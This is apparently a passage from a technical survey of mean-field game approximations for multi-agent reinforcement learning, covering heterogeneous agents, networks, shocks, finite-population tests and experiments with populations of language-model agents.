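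The same trade-off determines how many groups to use for a continuous characteristic. Suppose it is uniform between 0 and 1 and the modeller uses K groups of equal width. The root-mean-square difference from the group average is about 0.29/K. With all constants set to 1, the bound is

0.29/K + √(K/N).

For 10,000 agents, the bound is 0.30 with one group, 0.06 with 15 groups and 0.10 with 100. The number of groups that minimises the bound grows like N^(1/3), and with that number the bound shrinks only like N^(−1/3).

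This slower rate is probably an artefact of the proof. The firms react only to total production, and sorting the same 10,000 firms into finer groups doesn't make total production fluctuate more. In such models, the drawbacks of more groups are the computing time and the data needed to classify agents. The bound is more realistic when agents react to the distribution within a small group, as in the earlier example of 100 ambulances.

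Cont and Hu also show how to choose the groups when agents differ only in their rewards. In a large population, minimising the heterogeneity error for a given number of groups K is the K-means problem, a standard clustering task with plenty of available software. But their guarantee covers only the average agent, so an agent that fits its group badly may still gain a lot by deviating.

### Symmetrising a finite game

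Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, construct a mean-field game from any finite game, without dividing the agents into groups:

1. For each agent, average its rewards and transition probabilities over all ways of shuffling the other agents. The result depends only on how many of the others are in each state and take each action.
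2. Extend these functions from the distributions that N − 1 agents can form to all distributions. A theorem by Kirszbraun guarantees that this is possible without increasing the Lipschitz constant, measured in Euclidean distance.
3. Average the extended functions over all agents.

Let α be the largest ℓ1 difference between any agent's true transition probabilities and those of the constructed game, and let β be the largest difference in rewards. An equilibrium of the constructed game then has an exploitability in the original game of at most order

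(1/√N + α) H²(1 − L^H)/(1 − L) + βH.

The first part contains the familiar error for identical agents. The effect of α compounds as random noise does, but it does not shrink as N grows. For H = 20 and L = 1, with hidden constants of 1, a difference of 0.001 in transition probabilities raises the bound by up to 8, while the same difference in rewards raises it by only 0.02. A modeller with limited data should therefore put more effort into checking that agents have the same transition probabilities than that they have the same rewards.

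The construction always produces a Lipschitz game, but its Lipschitz constant may be very large. If changing one other agent's state and action can change an agent's reward by C, the constant can be of order CN. It stays bounded only if C shrinks like 1/N, a condition Yardim and He describe as having no dominant players. The server game has no dominant player but still violates this condition, because any agent can be the one who crashes the server. In that game C is 1, and the extended reward has an ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of N/2. Measuring C at several population sizes and checking whether CN keeps growing therefore tests for jumps in the reward as well as for dominant players.

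### Networks

In a network, two agents in the same state may face different distributions because they have different neighbours. *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) labels the agents with numbers between 0 and 1 and describes the network by a function W(x, y), called a **graphon**, which gives the density of links between agents with labels near x and those with labels near y. An agent with label x responds to its own neighbourhood distribution, which weights agents with label y by W(x, y).

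For example, if W(x, y) = 1 − xy, an agent with label 0 is linked to everyone, while an agent with label 1 is linked to half of the population. If W is constant, all agents face the same neighbourhood distribution, so an ordinary mean-field model is enough. A random network with equal link probabilities therefore needs no graphon if it has enough links.

Cui and Koeppl assume that rewards, transitions and W are Lipschitz. Their approximation theorem also allows W to jump between blocks of labels, for instance between two cities, as long as it is Lipschitz within each block. Their existence proof, however, requires W to be Lipschitz everywhere, because it treats an agent's label as part of its state.

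The guarantee is weaker than for identical agents. For large N, all but a small fraction of agents can gain at most ε by deviating. The exceptions are unavoidable because a few agents may have unusual neighbourhoods even in a very large network. The guarantee also gives no convergence rate, and Amini and colleagues describe the earlier discrete-time results on graphon games as asymptotic. To compute an equilibrium, one can divide the labels into classes and give each class one policy, similar to Cont and Hu's grouping.

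A graphon also requires a dense network, in which the number of neighbours grows in proportion to N. If every agent has ten contacts, the infected fraction among them has a standard deviation of up to 0.16, whether the population is a thousand or a billion, so no mean-field average over neighbours is accurate. *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean Field Games* (Cui, 2024) extends the approach to hypergraphs, where agents interact in groups of more than two, and lists Cui's joint work with Christian Fabian and Heinz Koeppl on sparse networks.

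For cooperating agents, the network sometimes has no effect on the average reward. Mondal and colleagues consider networks in which the weights each agent gives to others add up to 1, as do the weights it receives, so every agent counts equally in the population average. If rewards are affine in the distribution each agent sees, their average is the same as if every agent saw the whole population. Mondal and colleagues use this to obtain a 1/√N error without a graphon.

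Affine rewards and Lipschitz transitions are not enough, though. Suppose each agent sees exactly one other agent and moves to place 1 with a probability equal to the square of the share it sees there. That share is always 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. If half of the agents start at place 1, half are there at the next step, but the mean-field model predicts a quarter. To rule out this error, the transitions must have a similar affine form, or each agent must see a large, representative sample of the population.

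### A powerful agent

One agent, such as a central bank among households or a regulator among firms, may be too important to include in the mean field. A major-minor game models this agent separately, as the major player. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2024) gives the major player its own state, actions and rewards. The next distribution of the minor players depends on their current distribution, their policy, and the major player's state and action.

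Given the major player's history, the distribution of an infinite population of minor players is still predictable. But the major player's state changes at random, so the mean field is random too. Both kinds of player therefore need policies that react to the current distribution.

An equilibrium now requires the minor players' policy to be optimal for a single minor player who cannot affect the distribution, and the major player's policy to be optimal given that the distribution will respond to it. If transitions, rewards and all permitted policies are Lipschitz with fixed constants, such an equilibrium gives an approximate equilibrium of the finite game with an error of order 1/√N.

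Equilibria are not known to exist in general when policies react to a random mean field. Cui and colleagues suggest computing a candidate and checking its exploitability. Their algorithm divides the set of distributions into cells. Like the grid described earlier, this is practical only when there are few states. The resulting policies also jump at the boundaries between cells, which violates the Lipschitz assumption of the approximation theorem.

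### Shared shocks

Weather, news or a power failure acts like a major player who makes no decisions. Suppose 10 per cent of a population is infected, everyone socialises, infected people recover with probability 0.3, and the infection strength is either 0.2 or 1, depending on the weather. The infected fraction at the next step is 8.8 per cent at the lower strength and 16 per cent at the higher. A model that uses the average strength of 0.6 predicts 12.4 per cent, which is wrong by 3.6 percentage points in either case, whatever the population size. In a population of 10,000, random variation among individuals changes the infected fraction by only about 0.3 points.

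The repair is to keep the shared shock in the model and average only over individual randomness. In *On Laws of Large Numbers for Systems with Mean-Field Interactions*, Nguyen, Yin and Hoang (2019) prove in continuous time that, as the population grows, its distribution converges to that of one representative agent conditional on the history of the shocks. The 1/√N result for major-minor games includes shared shocks as a special case, under the same Lipschitz condition on policies.

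If agents observe past shocks, they can calculate the current distribution without measuring it. The modeller can then write policies as functions of the shock history instead of the distribution. This is convenient for a short game, but with two possible shocks per step there are about a million histories after 20 steps.

Policies also have to depend on the distribution that actually occurs when agents are uncertain about the model, because nobody can predict the population's path. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who know only a set of possible transition probabilities and prepare for the worst case. An equilibrium in continuous policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game for large enough N, but the theorem gives no rate. Conversely, limits of finite-game equilibria are equilibria of the infinite game, which often fails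 in other models.

### Agents that act at different times

Drivers choose a route only at junctions, and traders do not all place orders at the same moment. This asynchrony is a serious problem for the mean-action method described earlier, because idle agents have no action to average. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, points out that substituting each idle agent's last action introduces a bias that does not vanish as N grows.

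The population distribution is still well defined when only some agents act at each step, because idle agents also have a state. In Yang's model, B of the N agents act at each step, and the others follow separate transition probabilities. The next distribution is a weighted average of the two updates, with weights B/N and 1 − B/N. This assumes that the same share of agents acts in every state, which is false if drivers act only at junctions. The state should then include the time until the next decision, as in Guo and Laurière's traffic model.

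Yang proves a 1/√N bound on exploitability, provided the combined update is a contraction. If idle agents stay where they are, the update is a contraction only if θ + L_P < 1 for the active agents, where θ is the Dobrushin coefficient. As before, models in which active agents may choose to stay put violate this condition.

The constant in the bound does not depend on B, but it does depend on the number of steps. If agents act one at a time, it takes at least N steps for all of them to act once, so a fair comparison needs a longer horizon. A rough calculation suggests that the rate survives. With c = 1 − θ − L_P, each step reduces an existing error by a fraction of about cB/N, while the random choices of B agents add a variance of order B/N². The variance settles where the two effects balance, at order

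(B/N²) / (cB/N) = 1/(cN).

B cancels out, so the typical error is of order 1/√N whether one agent or many act at each step.

Yang's separate uniqueness theorem is harder to use because it requires the strength of a monotonicity condition to exceed a sum that measures how strongly values and policies react to the population. Few models, if any, are likely to satisfy this, but the error bound does not require a unique equilibrium.

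*Uniform-in-Time Convergence Rates to a Nonlinear Markov Chain* (Cohen and Huffman, 2025) studies populations in continuous time whose agents move between finitely many states at independent random moments. It proves that the expected value of a smooth function of the distribution differs from the mean-field prediction by order 1/N, and that this bound does not grow with time. Individual runs still fluctuate by about 1/√N. The theorem requires the infinite population to approach a single stationary distribution exponentially fast. This excludes an epidemic that can persist, since it has two stationary distributions. No such bound could hold for that epidemic, because the disease eventually dies out by chance in a finite population but lasts forever in the infinite model.

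## Testing the approximation on a finite population

The general bounds are often far larger than the true error, and many useful models don't satisfy the conditions the bounds require. A simulation of the N-agent game measures the error directly, given the mean-field policy π̂ and the flow μₜ that the mean-field model predicts.

1. Draw N initial states independently from μ₀ and let all agents follow π̂. Record the fraction of agents in each state at every step, and repeat this for a few hundred runs.
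2. In each run, compute the ℓ1 distance between the actual and predicted fractions at every step. Then average the distances over the runs.
3. Let one agent learn a new policy while the others keep π̂. When its rewards stop improving, freeze the learned policy and measure how much more it earns than π̂ in new runs.
4. Repeat all this for N = 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400. If the error shrinks like 1/√N, each fourfold increase in N halves it.

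The order of operations in step 2 matters because averaging over runs before comparing them with the prediction can hide a mismatch. In the six-state game in which agents follow the majority, about as many runs end with everyone on the left as on the right, so the average matches the predicted even split although no single run does. If agents face shared shocks, the modeller should also feed each run's shocks into the mean-field model before comparing its prediction with that run.

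An error that levels off as N grows points to something that doesn't average out, such as a shared shock, differences between agents or a mistake in the model. Exploitability also levels off if π̂ is only an approximate equilibrium. To test for this, the modeller can compute the exploitability of π̂ in the infinite model and check whether the curve levels off at that value. An error that keeps falling, but much more slowly than 1/√N, suggests that the population magnifies small deviations.

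Step 3 takes a lot of computation for large populations. Suppose an agent's total reward has a standard deviation of 2. Measuring a gain of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 3,200 runs of each policy, and measuring a gain of 0.01 with the same relative precision takes about 320,000. If the gain shrinks like 1/√N, the number of runs must grow in proportion to N. Each run also simulates N agents, so the total computation grows like N². Using the same random numbers for both policies reduces the number of runs, but stopping at a moderate N and extrapolating is usually sensible.

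### Bounding exploitability from below and above

A trained deviator has tried only some of the possible policies, so its gain is a lower bound on exploitability. If the learning algorithm gets stuck, the measured gain may be zero even though a much better policy exists. Cui and Koeppl warn that estimates of exploitability may be inaccurate when they rely on deep Q-learning, which represents action values with a neural network. The measured gain also depends on what the deviator observes, since an agent that sees only its own state cannot take advantage of fluctuations in the population.

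The modeller can check the learner on a game with a known answer. If all other drivers toss coins on Pigou's two roads, a competent learner should find that always taking the second road saves 15 minutes. The modeller should also train several deviators and measure the best one's gain in new runs, because picking the best one by training results favours lucky policies.

Cui and Koeppl did not test their policies on finite populations. They considered this intractable because an exact best response must account for the random population distribution. This is a good reason not to compute exact exploitability in a game with many states, but a lower bound is still possible. With only two states, even the exact calculation is feasible. The deviator only needs to track its own state and the number of other agents in the first state, which gives 2N combinations, or 2,000 for N = 1,000. Dynamic programming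 can solve a problem of this size, and the result shows how much of the possible gain the trained deviator missed.

An upper bound is also possible. Guo and Laurière describe one for a single agent's decision problem, based on linear programming. Choose a number vₜ(s) for each state and time such that, for every action a,

vₜ(s) ≥ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′),

with v equal to zero after the last step. Then no policy can earn more than vₜ(s) from state s at time t. This is clear at the last step, and the inequality extends it backwards one step at a time. The modeller can therefore take rough estimates of the optimal values and raise them until every inequality holds. If π̂ earns 10, a deviator earns 10.1 and the bound is 10.4, exploitability is between 0.1 and 0.4. In the finite game, s has to include the whole population's counts, so with many states this method is practical only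 in the infinite model.

### The epidemic with finitely many people

Suppose that, in the epidemic model with infection strength w = 0.8, recovery probability p = 0.3 and discount factor 0.9, keeping a distance carries a penalty of 2 per time step. The expected loss from socialising is then always below 1.95, so everyone socialises, whatever the others do. Exploitability is therefore zero for every N, and step 3 of the test will detect no problem, even though the predicted infected share can be badly wrong.

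#### Near the steady state

The prediction is good once the disease has settled at an infected share of 0.625. An infected person stays infected with probability 0.7, and a susceptible one becomes infected with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The random part of the next infected share therefore has variance

(0.625 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.5)/N = 0.225/N.

The population update map has a slope of 0.5 at this point, so half of any deviation, and therefore a quarter of its variance, carries over to the next step. In the long run the variance v satisfies v = 0.225/N + v/4, which gives v = 0.3/N. The infected share fluctuates with a standard deviation of √(0.3/N), which is 0.055 for 100 people and 0.0055 for 10,000. If people were infected independently with probability 0.625, the standard deviation for 10,000 people would be 0.0048, so interaction increases the fluctuations by about 13 per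 cent.

The average infected share is also slightly below 0.625, because fluctuations in either direction reduce the average of x(1 − x), which determines new infections. The difference is about 0.48/N, or 0.00005 for 10,000 people. A test that starts near the steady state would therefore show the expected 1/√N error in individual runs and a much smaller error in the average across runs.

#### Starting from one case

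Now suppose only one person is infected at first. The mean-field equation starts at x = 1/N and predicts that the infected share grows by half at each step until it approaches 0.625. In a finite population, the outbreak may die out by chance. The first person is still infected at the next step with probability 0.7, and the number of new infections is approximately Poisson with mean 0.8. The probability that the person recovers at that step without infecting anyone is therefore 0.3 × e^(−0.8), or about 13 per cent.

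Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one case eventually dies out. While cases are rare, each one starts its own independent chain of infections, and all the chains have to end. So

q = (0.3 + 0.7q) e^(−0.8(1−q)).

The relevant solution is q = 0.28. N does not appear in the equation, so the outbreak dies out about 28 per cent of the time in any large population, usually within five steps. The outbreaks that survive have about 1.4 times as many cases early on as the model predicts, because the model correctly predicts the early average over all runs, including those that die out. Once the surviving outbreaks have settled, the average infected share over all runs is about 0.45 instead of 0.625.

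This failure is possible because the slope of the update map is 1.5 at zero. If the slope were at most 1, the model would also predict that the disease dies out. With a slope of 1.5, a difference of one case grows by half at each step. In a population of 10,000, that difference starts as 0.0001 of the population but affects a large part of it after about 23 steps. With a million people this takes about 34 steps, only 11 more for a population a hundred times larger.

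The quality of the approximation therefore depends on how N and time grow together:

- **Fixed time, growing N.** The average infected share after t steps is at most 1.5^t/N. Both this and the mean-field prediction go to zero as N grows, so the limit theorem holds.
- **Time growing like log N.** If there are enough steps for an outbreak to develop, the infected share is zero in 28 per cent of runs and close to 0.625 in the rest, however large N is.
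- **Fixed N, growing time.** As noted earlier, the disease eventually dies out. The expected time until this happens grows exponentially with N. A long simulation with ten people will show it, but one with several hundred will not.

If 10 per cent of people are infected at first, the long-run infected share is 0.625 when N goes to infinity before time does, but zero when time goes to infinity first. A test should therefore use the horizon and the initial number of cases that matter in the application. A test that starts with 10 per cent infected would almost never show early extinction. With ten initial cases, the probability of early extinction is only about three in a million, so a modeller can simulate the first few cases individually and then switch to the mean-field equation.

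### Published tests

Yang's 2026 experiments on agents that act at different times include a direct test of the predicted distribution. Agents arrive in batches, and each makes one irreversible choice among five resources. Each resource is worth a fixed amount (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5) minus the square of the fraction of agents using it. When agents arrived one at a time, the error in the predicted fractions fell from 0.019 for 50 agents to 0.003 for 2,000. This 6.3-fold drop matches a rate of 1/√N for a population 40 times as large.

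The size of these errors is less certain than their rate. If 500 agents choose simultaneously and independently, the full ℓ1 distance should average at least 0.03, but Yang reports 0.009. The reported figure may be an average over resources rather than a sum.

With 100 agents, the learned policies earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent at every batch size from 1 to 100. A myopic rule, which always picks the resource that currently looks best, did about equally well when agents arrived one at a time. It earned only 0.5 when all the agents chose at once, because they all picked the same resource.

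However, a policy can earn a high average reward without being close to an equilibrium. In the infinite version of this game, 62.5 per cent of agents choose the best resource in equilibrium, the rest choose the second best, and everyone earns 1.109. A planner could raise the average to 1.17 by sending some agents to the third resource, but an agent who then always chose the best one would gain 0.12. So a policy that earns 1.158 may be further from equilibrium than one that earns 1.109. Yang could have settled the question by training a deviator, but did not.

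Yang's other experiment is a queueing game in which 50 to 150 agents repeatedly choose among five servers over 80 steps. When a queue exceeds a server's capacity, the service rate falls to a fifth. With 50 agents, the learned policy earned 30 per cent more than the myopic rule. The gain was 21 per cent with 100 agents and about 10 per cent with 150. These results show that planning ahead is useful, but they don't test the mean-field approximation. Capacities grow in proportion to the number of agents, so the service rate always jumps at the same fraction of the population. Because of this jump, the transitions have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Yang's error bound does not cover this game.

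Yardim and He looked for profitable deviations in two games with slightly unequal agents, a version of rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents and 10 steps and an epidemic with 1,000 agents and 20 steps. They searched for a best response with a bandit algorithm, which tries many options and tests the promising ones more often. The search took about two hours per policy, compared with 5 to 20 minutes for training. Exploitability quickly fell to a low level when all agents shared one policy, but agents that each learned a separate policy struggled to converge.

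They also computed the exact mean-field equilibrium of the epidemic and measured how its exploitability among 1,000 agents changed as the agents became less alike. Exploitability stayed small until the differences in transition probabilities or rewards reached about 0.1, and then rose. The test could not have revealed early extinction, because each agent starts infected with probability 1/2. In a third game, 1,000 taxis serve customers on a grid with more than 2³⁰ states. For this game, Yardim and He compared only average rewards, and the shared policy again did best.

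Cui and colleagues tested three major-minor games, in which the major player is a government in an epidemic, a caterer who refills buffets, or a regulator of advertising. They averaged rewards over 1,000 runs, or 5,000 for the buffets, with up to about 200 minor players. As the number of players grew, the averages approached the mean-field prediction, even though the policies violated the theorem's Lipschitz condition. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary in these games. But the comparison covers only the case where all agents follow the computed policies, and averages can hide large errors in individual runs.

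| Experiment | Agents | Compared with the mean-field prediction | Search for profitable deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, resources | 10 to 2,000 | Distribution | No |
| Yang, queues | 50 to 150 | No | No |
| Yardim and He, rock-paper-scissors and epidemic | 2,000 and 1,000 | No | Yes |
| Yardim and He, taxis | 1,000 | No | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Up to about 200 | Average rewards | Only in the infinite model |

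None of these experiments combines a search for deviations with several population sizes, so none of them tests whether exploitability falls like 1/√N.

### Populations of language models

Testing is especially important for language-model agents, because no formula gives their Lipschitz constants. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Cheng Qian, July 2026) reports the most relevant experiment so far. Qian, an independent researcher, committed the predictions and decision rules to a public repository before running the experiment.

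Twenty agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly chose among 16 positions numbered 0 to 15. The reward rose steadily from zero at position 0 to 12g at position 12 and then fell. Position 0, the target, gave a separate bonus b. Agents also received an extra reward of 1 for being at the same position as their neighbours. Qian tested three values of g and three of b, running each combination eight times, for 72 runs in total.

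The hypothesis was that the population's average distance from the target would be proportional to Vg/b, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. This formula applies only if agents stay spread out, so Qian required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for evenly scattered agents. The largest V in any run was 4.85, and the median was 0.00. None of the nine combinations met the requirements, so the formal verdict was that the experiment could not test the hypothesis.

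The agents' behaviour was close to a step function. When the bonus exceeded the peak reward 12g, all 20 agents sat at the target in all eight runs. When the peak reward was larger, they usually gathered at or near position 12. In three combinations where the peak reward was only slightly larger, one of the eight runs ended close to the target instead. These three runs used the same random seed, so they are probably not independent.

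#### Why this is not a test of Lipschitz continuity

Qian varied the incentives, whereas the Lipschitz conditions concern changes in the population distribution. Agents can respond suddenly to incentives even when these conditions hold. For example, if there were no dividend for sitting with others, the agents' rewards and transitions would not depend on one another, so L_R and L_P would be zero and a mean-field model would be exact for any N. Rational agents would still all move from position 0 to position 12 as soon as 12g exceeded b.

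Some individual runs are more worrying for a mean-field game. With g = 2 and b = 18, one run ended with nearly everyone at the target, although the reward at position 12 was 24. If the dividend is at most 1 per agent, an agent at the target could have gained at least 5 by moving alone. So the agents were far from a best response, perhaps because they followed each other more than the rewards justified. If so, their policies may have a large Lipschitz constant L_π, but the experiment did not measure it.

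A researcher could measure the slope of an agent's response by keeping the rewards fixed, telling the agent that 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 100 per cent of the others are at one of two positions, and asking for its choice 1,000 times in each case. Comparing neighbouring cases would give the slope with a standard error of about 0.2. The 11,000 calls would cost around $35 at Qian's average of about a third of a cent per call.

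#### How much weight the result can bear

All 72 runs used one model from one company, 20 agents, 18 rounds and one kind of reward. Two earlier experiments in the same research programme tested the same formula on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Together with the 72 runs, they cover only two models, and Qian lists replication with other companies' models as an open task. Since the population size was the same in every run, the results also don't show whether fluctuations shrink as N grows.

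Qian suggests that interventions in such populations either switch the whole group to another outcome or do nothing. In one comparison, which Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus b from 6 to 6.5 did not move the population to the target, while lowering g from 0.7 to 0.2 moved it there in every run. But b rose by 8 per cent while g fell by 71 per cent, and only the change in g made the bonus larger than the peak reward. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that language-model populations respond gradually to incentives, but it does not show that mean-field models cannot describe them.

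#### Agents that make the same mistakes

Language-model agents in a population often run on the same model, which can weaken the averaging that mean-field models rely on. If 10,000 copies receive the same prompt and sample their answers separately, their choices are independent given that prompt, so the fraction choosing each answer will be close to the model's probability for it. But this probability changes from prompt to prompt, in the same direction for every copy.

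Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of error on half of all questions and a 30 per cent chance on the other half, so its average error rate is 20 per cent. With 10,000 independent agents that each have this average error rate, the fraction of wrong answers to a question would have a standard deviation of 0.004. With 10,000 copies of the model, the fraction is close to 10 per cent for some questions and 30 per cent for others, so its standard deviation is 0.1. Sixteen independent agents would have the same standard deviation, and as with correlated coins, adding more copies does not reduce it. A retrieved document or an update to the model can also shift all copies together.

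Qian guarded against one form of this problem by giving each agent its own random labels for the positions, so that a shared preference for a particular label would cancel out. This does not remove other shared habits, such as a common way of weighing the bonus against the dividend. Because all the agents used the same model, the experiment cannot separate agreement caused by the rewards from agreement caused by the model.

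To detect shared errors, a modeller can run the population on many prompts and compare how much the fractions vary between prompts with how much they vary between repeated runs of one prompt. If the variation between prompts does not shrink as N grows, the prompt acts as a shared shock and belongs in the mean-field model. Using several language models reduces this variation only to the extent that they make different mistakes.
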